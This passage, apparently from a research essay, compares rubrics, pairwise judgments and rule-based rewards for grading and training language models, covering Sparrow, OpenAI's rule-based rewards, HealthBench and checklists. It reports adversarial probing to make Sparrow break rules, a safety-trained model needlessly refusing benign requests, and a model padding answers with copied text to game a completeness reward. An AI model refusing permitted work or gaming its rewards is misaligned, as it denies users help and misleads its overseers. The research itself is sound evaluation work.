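Lawyers don't have to compare every pair, however. Each comparison involves two answers, so it takes 0.96 minutes per answer, and about five comparisons per answer take as long as one rubric score. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), an analysis of 101 datasets, finds that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Ten would take a lawyer 9.6 minutes per answer, twice as long as one rubric score. One rubric score may not be reliable enough either, so a strict comparison of the time required would have to hold accuracy constant. That is impossible on these legal tasks, because even the average of about 17 rubric scores often put the answers in the wrong order.

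Comparative judgement takes too much examiner time for large exams. Kelly (2021), in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, calculated the workload for an English-language exam run by AQA, an exam board in England. More than 500,000 students produced over a million scripts. At 20 judgments per script and eight decisions an hour, the existing 4,500 examiners would each have to work 55 hours a week for five weeks, instead of about 15 hours a week.

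The 4.73 minutes for a rubric score leave out the time it took to write the rubric. Nagl reports that each item in a Chinese legal benchmark, including its rubric, took about three expert hours to build. Placing a new answer by comparing it with ten old ones takes a lawyer 19 minutes, so three hours would cover about nine new answers. Beyond that number, a rubric takes less expert time if a language model can apply it without further expert help.

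But a model can also make the comparisons, or developers can train a reward model on the lawyers' choices, as they do for chatbots. So easy reuse is not unique to rubrics, and it helps little if the rubric gives the wrong order. GPT-5.4's win rate with the legal rubrics was 0.427, worse than guessing.

Rubrics are uniquely good at providing reasons. Kelly points out that a student graded by comparison could hardly find out why they received their mark, and might have to show that the whole exercise was flawed to appeal it. German law requires examiners to give candidates the essential reasons for a grade. A developer who wants to know why a model's legal memos are getting worse needs similar reasons.

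### Keeping the criteria that judges can apply

If the problem lies with individual criteria, one could try to remove the bad ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do this by measuring how often several judges give the same answer on a criterion. They call the result its measurability:

measurability = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + all outputs judged)

If all the judges agree on 18 of 20 outputs for a criterion, it scores 19/22, or 0.86. If they agree on 14 of 20, it scores 0.68. With a threshold of 0.80, the method keeps the first criterion and drops the second. It needs no human labels, but it needs at least three judges to be informative.

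Chen and colleagues tested the filter on the *JudgmentBench* rubrics. The judges' majority answers on individual criteria agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.604 before filtering and 0.743 on the criteria that remained. Agreement rose partly because the filter removed harder criteria.

It doesn't solve the problem of ties. Every judge may agree that all the answers identify the filing deadline, which makes the criterion highly measurable and useless for ranking them. Chen and colleagues address this in a separate step that favors informative criteria:

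information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the chance that an output of a given quality meets the criterion, and a is how sharply that chance rises with quality. When a = 1, a criterion that half the outputs meet provides 0.25 units of information, and one that 95% meet provides 0.05.

Choosing criteria this way worked very well on financial reports. For one type of task, 49 chosen criteria achieved a target correlation that took 131 random ones. It helped much less on the legal tasks. Chen and colleagues chose criteria from one half of the rubrics and checked the resulting ranking against the other half. The correlation, averaged over different numbers of criteria, was 0.315, compared with 0.205 for random choices and more than 0.9 for the financial reports. Different criteria thus produced quite different rankings of the same legal work.

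Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a quality that none of the criteria covers. They compare filtered rubrics with unfiltered ones, not with pairwise choices, so their results don't show that better criteria would close the gap the lawyers' study found.

### Judging wholes and adding up parts

The case for comparison is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), showed how to turn choices into a scale. Like the later Bradley–Terry model, his method assumes that people's impressions of an object vary at random, though it uses a slightly different curve. In his simplest case, where all impressions vary equally and independently, the formula is:

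distance between A and B = 1.414 × z

Here z is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the share of judges who prefer A. The lawyers' 66.9% gives a z of 0.44 and a distance of 0.62 standard deviations of a single impression. Thurstone's paper derives a scale from comparisons but doesn't test whether people compare more reliably than they rate.

Pollitt (2004) proposed the method for schools in *Let's stop marking exams*. When an examiner compares two scripts, the examiner's strictness or leniency cancels out because it affects both equally. Pollitt also doubted that adding up many small marks would produce the right overall judgment, since nothing guarantees that the marks are weighted correctly. He noted that senior examiners often found that, among scripts with the same total, some deserved an A and others didn't.

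To save time, Pollitt proposed pairing scripts of similar quality, because a comparison that could go either way provides the most information. If one script has a 90% chance of winning, the result provides only 36% as much. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays this way and reported a reliability of 0.97. But *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* warns that the usual reliability statistic can be too high when an algorithm chooses pairs based on earlier judgments.

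Averaging many people's grades can also produce high reliability. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors gave the same essays ordinary grades, without a scoring guide or comparisons. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

Other research favors judging the parts. In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), Hillel Einhorn had three pathologists examine biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was usually fatal at the time. They rated nine features of each slide and then its overall severity. The overall ratings were nearly useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings had some success, so the pathologists had seen relevant information in the slides but failed to combine it.

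Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. In one example, people used ten measures to predict graduate students' grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while adding up the ten measures with equal weights gave 0.60. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information.

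This seems to contradict the lawyers' results, but Einhorn and Dawes worked with measures that bore some relation to a known outcome, such as survival. On most of the legal criteria, good and bad answers got the same score, so no formula could use those scores to tell them apart. Dawes's result also suggests that the problem with the legal rubrics was more what the criteria measured than their exact weights.

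Einhorn's pathologists also gave their overall ratings to one slide at a time, so his study tested an overall rating against the sum of ratings for separate parts. It did not test comparisons between slides. The legal study changed two things at once, because the lawyers judged whole answers when they compared and separate properties when they scored. Their better results with comparisons could come from either change.

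### Comparing paintings one property at a time

A study of art experts separates the two. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts assess 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Five experts covered each of three categories. They rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on each dimension and compared pairs of paintings on the same dimensions. Deciding which of two paintings has the better composition is a comparison, but it concerns a named property.

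Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the experts' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. So comparing seems to improve agreement even when all the experts have to judge the same property.

The comparisons took far more work, since each expert made 3,060 of them but only 250 ratings. A five-point scale also forces many of the 50 paintings in a category into ties. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgments. But the result concerns agreement, and there is no outcome like survival to show which ranking of the paintings is correct.

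A ranking doesn't show whether the best painting in a group is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to order the paintings, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to set the scale. Two statistical methods produced almost the same scores with these anchors, differing by an average of 0.157 points. The average difference rose to 0.282 points without the anchors.

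In a legal version, lawyers would compare each answer with a few reference answers, one criterion at a time, and give a reason for each choice. According to Nagl, nobody has tested this yet.

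## Judging one safety rule at a time

Criteria were so poor at ranking the lawyers' answers partly because a legal memo can be good in one way and bad in another. Safety requirements are often simpler, because a single threat can make an answer unacceptable whatever its other merits. DeepMind and OpenAI each tried to take advantage of this by splitting safety into short rules and judging answers against each rule separately. People did the judging for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow (2022), while a language model did most of it for OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which the company used from the launch of GPT-4.

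Both systems are now historical. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) presents Sparrow as a proof of concept with preliminary rules, and OpenAI introduced a different kind of safety training with GPT-5.

### Sparrow's two rating tasks

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions and can search Google for evidence. They divided the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rule had to make sense to a rater who had not read the others.

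Raters worked on two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies, which is ordinary verdict supervision. In the other, each rater tried to talk Sparrow into breaking one assigned rule, then judged whether Sparrow had broken it on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

The second task produced 14,576 conversations and about 27,500 ratings of individual rules. The first task produced about 50,000 comparisons, and the researchers reused another 23,000 from an earlier project, so verdicts still made up most of the human data.

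Each kind of judgment was used to train a separate reward model. The preference model scores a reply as a whole. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed that rule. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules.

### Putting rules and preferences together

The best version of Sparrow drafts eight replies, four of them with search results, and shows the one with the highest combined score:

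score = sigmoid(r − average r) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score and each p is the probability that the reply follows one rule. Suppose a reply has an average preference score and a probability of 0.99 on all 23 rules. Its total score is 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.50. A second reply almost certainly breaks one rule (0.01) and has 0.99 on the others, which lowers the rule part to 0.81. If its preference score is 0.6 above average, the preference part is 0.65 and the total is 0.52, so Sparrow shows the second reply. A high enough preference score can therefore outweigh a rule violation.

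For reinforcement learning, the researchers instead added the preference score to the average rule score, after putting all the scores on a common scale. They also subtracted small penalties for length and a large one for bad formatting.

### What the separate rule model added

People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reports that they succeeded about three times as often with the original model. Training on preferences alone made the replies more popular but also increased violations. Adding either the rule model's score or hostile conversations to the training reduced violations, and adding both worked best. Many of the raters who chose between replies had never done a rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

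Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that web pages often seemed to support replies that broke these rules, and that the rules had too little data because the researchers limited raters' exposure to upsetting material. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the medical rule had 1,168 ratings and the rule against threats, which is not among the rules listed above, had 517.

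Asking about specific rules also made raters more consistent. Two raters judged each rule on the same set of conversations. Agreement (alpha) was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules, compared with 0.37 on whether it broke one general rule against harmful statements. It was 0.44 for choosing the best of three replies, which is a different task. Specific rules weren't always clear, however, and agreement on microaggressions was low.

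The rule model also learned efficiently. The researchers trained it and a general safety classifier on the same conversations and tested both on whether any rule had been broken. The rule model reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the general classifier. Trained on half the data, it still reached 0.81. But the rule model answered a written question, while the general classifier had a new output layer, so the wording of the rules may not account for the whole gap.

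A general rule still helped people find harms that the specific rules missed. They found such a harm in at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which they probed for harm of any kind.

### From a policy to a reward

OpenAI's method needs far fewer human judgments. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts with a policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each a type of response. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, meaning a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm gets a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic. A harmless request gets an answer.

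The policy becomes a reward in five steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into 21 yes-or-no propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology".
2. A grader reads a request, an answer and one proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number that describes the answer.
3. Written rules rank the combinations. For a hard refusal, a polite refusal comes first, a judgmental one second and a forbidden answer last.
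4. A language model writes four answers of different quality to each request, and a fitting program looks for weights that put them in the right order.
5. During training, the weighted sum is added to a helpfulness reward.

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a number from the grader, and each w is the weight on that number. The helpfulness reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers to harmless requests. The AI system therefore learns helpfulness from verdicts and safety from concepts.

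Suppose a user asks for malware, and the fitted weights for three propositions are +2 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −3 for forbidden content. The numbers here are made up:

| Answer | Refuses | Judgmental | Forbidden content | Helpfulness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Working malware | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.7 |

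The polite refusal earns 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 from the rules and 0.2 for helpfulness. On helpfulness alone, the malware would have come first. The fitting program minimizes this penalty for each pair of answers:

penalty = max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better one)

With all weights at zero, the penalty for the pair of polite refusal and malware is 1 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. With the weights above, every better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one, so all the penalties are zero. The real system has 18 to 23 weights for each type of response, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When the researchers set the weights by hand instead, the model generally refused more harmless requests.

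The written rules determine the order of answers used to fit these weights, so no person compares answers. The method does depend on how accurately the grader judges propositions. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time on average, ranging from 82.9% for whether an answer was complete and accurate to 99.6% for threatening language. The smallest was right only 43.8% of the time. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used many of the same examples to improve the grader's instructions.

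### Safety against needless refusals

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety ratings. Annotators who knew the policy well followed detailed guidelines to score four answers to each request from 1 to 7. The experiment therefore compares two ways of teaching one written policy, not rules with free judgment. Someone at OpenAI told VentureBeat that "safe is subjective" and that narrowing the instructions given to people eventually produces the same rules a model would get.

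Researchers who did not know which model had written which answer then judged the results:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about one safe request in seven. For example, it declined to explain how to steal a base in baseball. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. By this measure, even the model without safety training scores higher than the one trained on human ratings, and the difference between the model without safety training and the rule-based model could be due to chance.

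A developer who worries more about unsafe answers might prefer the model trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe requests from real users, Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 1.2% of that model's answers, compared with 4.8% for the rule-based model and 14.3% for the helpfulness-only model.

Some of the needless refusals came from a flaw in the data. The first model trained on human ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe requests in its training data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had mostly seen refusals that deserved high scores. The researchers added bad refusals from a list of about 50 and retrained. The table shows the corrected model, which might have improved further with a better balanced dataset.

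The rule-based method used 518 answers labeled by the researchers, while the human ratings covered about 6,700 requests with four answers each, or nearly 27,000 answers. These counts overstate the savings in effort, because each of the 518 answers needed labels for many propositions, probably several thousand labels in total. Both methods relied on the same large collection of helpfulness judgments. When Mu and colleagues cut the human ratings to 518 answers, a medium-sized model had a combined score of 81.5, compared with 94.1 for rule-based rewards. The researchers call this comparison a ballpark estimate because different annotators produced the two sets.

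### Marking the error instead of choosing the answer

Neither system shows the model which sentence was at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark errors in answers to factual questions. Annotators highlighted passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that contained false or unverifiable claims. They also noted any missing information.

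Each type of error has its own reward model. The first gives +1 or −1 after each part of a sentence, the second does the same after each full sentence, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness. A false claim in the second sentence therefore lowers the reward at that point.

The same workers also judged all six pairs among four answers to a question. This took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as marking the errors in one answer. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

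Two workers agreed on irrelevance for 83% of sentence parts, on factual errors for 92% of sentences and on completeness for 85% of answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. About three quarters of the answers were incomplete, so chance agreement on completeness would be about 62.5%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.60. Wu and colleagues say that workers agreed less on the pairwise choices but give no figure.

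The separate judgments were also easier for a model to learn. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. When people judged answers to 200 new questions, training on marked errors had produced fewer factual errors and less irrelevant material than training on preferences. The answers it produced were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. People preferred them overall 30.5% of the time, preferred the other answers 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. With 200 questions, that last difference could easily be chance. There is good evidence that marking errors reduces those errors, but weaker evidence that people prefer the resulting answers.

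The three rewards also traded off against one another. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, but also less complete and less accurate. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of its source material, which raised the completeness score but made the answers worse. The relevance reward had prevented this simple form of gaming.

### When the policy changes

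Developers often revise what they want a model to refuse, and human feedback collected under an old policy can then become outdated. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* gives this as a reason for using rules, which are easy to edit.

GPT-5 provides an example of such a change. Under the rules Mu and colleagues used, a hard refusal was supposed to contain only the refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a newer policy that rewards refusals for offering safe alternatives. With rule-based rewards, developers could change the proposition "offers safe alternatives" from undesired to desired and refit the weights. The old human ratings would be harder to reuse, because a long refusal that got a 4 may have lost points for offering alternatives or for lecturing the user, and developers couldn't tell which from the number.

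A new proposition still needs instructions for the grader and some labeled answers to check those instructions. After any edit, the chatbot also needs more training before its behavior changes, but the developers don't have to collect thousands of new ratings.

DeepMind could reuse some of Sparrow's data if it changed the rules. It could drop one rule or change its weight and keep the ratings for the other 22. If it reworded a rule, the old ratings would still reflect the old wording. The rule model might apply the new wording correctly, since it reads the rule as text, but Glaese and colleagues did not test this. The preference comparisons would still reflect a mix of unrecorded reasons.

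Mu and colleagues tested the effect of outdated labels by training a medium-sized model on old safety data, which gave it a combined score of 87.7. Adding rule-based rewards without replacing the old data raised the score to 94.2, about the same as using the rules with no human safety ratings. They report that the gain came mainly from fewer needless refusals, but two column headings in their table of raw scores appear to be swapped. With the headings corrected, most of the gain is in safety. In either case, adding the rules largely made up for the old labels.

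### Where rules fail

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its approach as well as its rules. Under the earlier approach, the request determined whether the model should comply or refuse, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks what current and battery will reliably ignite a small charge for fireworks. The person may be preparing a legal display or building a bomb. OpenAI's earlier model o3 treated the request as harmless and gave full instructions. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications but suggested manufacturers' data sheets and offered to draft a checklist.

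GPT-5's training penalizes unsafe content in the answer according to its severity and rewards safe answers for being helpful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI says the new method also did better on such requests in controlled experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had added new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra harder to trick into unsafe behavior.

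Context can also matter when the type of request is clear. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators comparing answers to people at risk of self-harm favored those that included a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Under the propositions for a soft refusal, an answer is marked down for providing resources. That prevents the error, but it also penalizes giving the number to an American who needs it. A better rule would depend on where the person lives, which the model may not know.

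Rules can also conflict with helpfulness. Under its medical rule, Sparrow was not to offer medical advice and was to suggest a doctor instead. Answer A in the paracetamol example would probably break that rule by giving the child's dose, even though the dose earned it the most points under the rubric. A weighted sum will settle such a conflict, but the weights may not reflect what anyone would decide about that particular case.

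Even one rule can be hard to apply. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a discussion about a user who asked Sparrow to help find a boyfriend "kind and caring, like you". One researcher thought Sparrow had wrongly assumed that the user was a woman, and another pointed out that it hadn't. A third noticed a different problem, that Sparrow's reply ("I'm clearly not a male") could suggest that it had a gender.

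Some harms appear only across many conversations. Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes every time and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On one test of social bias, where 0 means balanced and 1 means always favoring the stereotype, reinforcement learning raised the average score on ambiguous questions from 0.05 to 0.10. The rule model could not have detected this because it scored one conversation at a time.

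A longer list of rules covers more cases but is harder to use. Glaese and colleagues let raters judge at most five rules per conversation, because people can't keep many in mind at once. Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's supervisors, told VentureBeat that a much longer list would probably need a hierarchy, with detailed rules under general ones. General principles, such as those in Constitutional AI, cover more situations, but Mu and colleagues object that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful.

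## Physicians' rubrics as tests and as training rewards

OpenAI could apply the same 21 propositions to every safety answer because a polite refusal looks much the same whatever the request. Medical answers vary more, so a good medical rubric is usually written for the individual case. Criteria for advice about a feverish child, for example, are useless for grading a summary of blood tests. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test for medical chatbots, uses case-specific criteria on a large scale. Researchers have since trained models on these criteria and on similar ones written by language models.

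### How HealthBench works

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. The criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), language models generated most of the conversations, and the median conversation has 11 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10.

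Most criteria apply to a single conversation. For example, a physician might require the correct dose for the child in that conversation. Another 34 criteria apply to many conversations. A reply fails one of these if it asks the user for more information, which makes sense when the user has already told the model everything it needs.

GPT-4.1 marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how the marks become a score. In words, the formula is:

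score = (points for desired criteria met − points for faults present) / total points for desired criteria

The final result is the average score over all conversations. In the paracetamol example, answer A states the dose (+5) in plain language (+2) but omits the warning signs (worth 3), so it scores 7/10. Answer B scores 3/10. If A had also recommended aspirin (−4), it too would have scored 3/10. Avoiding a fault earns no points under this formula, so a blank reply scores zero instead of the 4/14 it got earlier.

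### How often physicians agree

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark whether replies met the 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 marks from 186 physicians. Each case paired one reply with one criterion, and nearly always two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

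Physicians agreed with each other 77.5% of the time on whether a criterion was met, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) was roughly 0.36. People comparing chatbot answers and research reports had lower raw agreement, at 71% to 73%, but a higher kappa of 0.43 to 0.45. The tasks differ too much to rank, but short, separate criteria clearly did not make physicians unusually consistent.

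OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians within the same range. These percentages may not be simple rates of agreement, because they are close to the physicians' macro F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.73. Macro F1 measures accuracy on "met" and "unmet" marks separately and averages the two, so it gives extra weight to the rarer "unmet" marks. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did at least as well as the average physician on five of the test's seven themes and was never in the bottom third. These results cover only the shared criteria, not how consistently physicians or models apply the thousands of criteria for single conversations.

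Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks and the choice of criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. They attribute this remainder to disagreement over particular cases, which overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the reply itself, and some replies do meet a criterion while others don't. If two physicians disagree in 22.5% of cases, disagreement contributes about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18, or roughly 62%.

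A separate analysis supports their conclusion better. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and their specialty made no detectable difference. Missing information mattered more, as physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine had no clear answer.

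So adding a patient's age or medication to a conversation may improve agreement between physicians more than rewording the criteria would. Most of the disagreement would probably remain, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of it. Some may come from physicians who would mark the same case differently a second time, but how much is unknown because no physician judged the same case twice.

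### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as training rewards for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. GPT-4o, not physicians, wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. Both models worked from reference answers in existing datasets. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each.

The researchers call their fixed weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, a grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

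One of their medical rubrics shows how a fixed sum can fail. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood during the first four hours. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The two replies in this table are invented, and the weights are the ones the researchers used in training:

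| Criterion | Weight | Gives all 780 mEq, with working | Gives 150 mEq, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | met | unmet |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | unmet | met |
| Explains why the dose is only partial | 0.7 | unmet | unmet |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | met | unmet |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | unmet |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | unmet | unmet |
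| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | unmet | met |
| Score | | 2.4/5.3 ≈ 0.45 | 1.9/5.3 ≈ 0.36 |

The dangerous reply scores higher because the points for its arithmetic make up for the wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation. A strict grader might reverse the order, since the full criterion for the calculation also requires the reply to move on to the lower dose. *ClinConsensus* limits compensation by requiring a reply to meet a minimum share of its criteria. With implicit aggregation, a grader can decide that the overdose outweighs everything else, but isn't guaranteed to.

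The main baseline was training with a grader that gave each answer one score from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with implicit aggregation raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to that baseline. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the test, so part of this gain could reflect its grading biases. This concern doesn't apply to the 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

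A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. The researchers trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. All three rubric versions used implicit aggregation.

| What the grader had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
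| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the grader a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without a reference answer, so much of the benefit comes from having something specific to check. Physicians' rubrics did no better than model-written rubrics based on a reference answer, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to rank the two. This result doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because the best model-written rubrics relied on reference answers, some of which may come from experts. *ClinAlign* (2026) has physicians revise rubrics that a model drafts.

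Weighting the criteria hardly affected the score, which fits Dawes's argument for equal weights. The score was 38.8% without labels such as "essential" and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues did not compare their rubrics with a reward model trained on people's choices.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes that comparison, though for general requests instead of medical ones. No person wrote or applied its checklists. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, did both, in these steps:

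1. Four smaller models answer a user's request, with varying success.
2. Qwen2.5-72B reads the answers and writes a list of yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, each with a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The model being trained writes two new answers.
4. Qwen2.5-72B rates each answer on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the ratings are averaged. For anything a computer can check exactly, such as a required keyword, it also writes a small program, and the program's result counts for half.
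5. A weighted average decides which answer is better, and the model trains on that preference.

The last step turns a list of concepts back into a pairwise preference. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They also generated some checklists from the request alone, and these led to weaker results on two of three tests.

They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the checklists and with two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Higher is better in every row:

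| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| IFEval, lenient scoring | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 37.1 |

The paper's title is too strong. Checklists did best on the first three tests, but those tests measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions, so they resemble checklists themselves. Skywork, a reward model, did better on the last two, which compare answers to more general requests. A fairer conclusion is that checklists helped more consistently, but a good reward model helped more with general quality.

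There is stronger evidence that the checklist itself matters. When Qwen2.5-72B gave each answer an overall rating instead, also averaged over 25 tries, training on those ratings lowered the trained model's scores to 70.3 on FollowBench and 76.1 on InFoBench. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of gibberish. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

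Checklists were much worse than the reward models at predicting which answer people consider better. On the safety questions in RewardBench, they picked the right answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. A method can therefore be better for training on instructions even if it matches human verdicts less well. Grading the answers with checklists took about four days on eight high-end processors. Using five ratings per question instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

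### Does splitting a judgment make it more consistent?

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested this on student essays and on answers to detailed instructions. People had already scored both sets, overall and on each criterion. The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 do the same and measured their agreement with the human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

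On the detailed instructions, splitting made agreement worse:

| How the model graded | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Each criterion in a separate request | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| All criteria in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |

When the models judged all the criteria together, they marked nearly every one as met. Having them judge one criterion at a time mostly fixed this, but the results were no better than those from the overall score. One reason may be that the researchers counted the share of criteria met, which gives trivial and central requirements equal weight.

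In essay grading, GPT-4o agreed with people more on four of five separate criteria than on overall quality for one assignment, but less on all eight criteria across the other two. Adding context and three graded examples improved its agreement on every criterion. These figures measure agreement with different human scores, and people may score "language" less consistently than overall quality, so we can't tell from them which kind of rubric is better.

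GPT-4o's overall scores also matched its separate scores more closely (0.75 or higher) than people's overall scores matched theirs (0.59 to 0.68). This might mean that the model forms one impression of an essay and repeats it under each heading. But the human overall and separate scores came from different people, which would also lower the match between them.

Google's *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* supports splitting a judgment into separate questions. Experts and non-experts judging health answers agreed more when they answered precise yes-or-no questions than when they used rating scales, and they took about half the time. Google Research reports that they saved time by skipping questions that didn't apply to the case. The lawyers were slower with rubrics, but their alternative was a quick comparison rather than rating scales. Splitting seems to help when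 each question is relevant to the case and easy to answer, and much less when the grader still has to interpret the question.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

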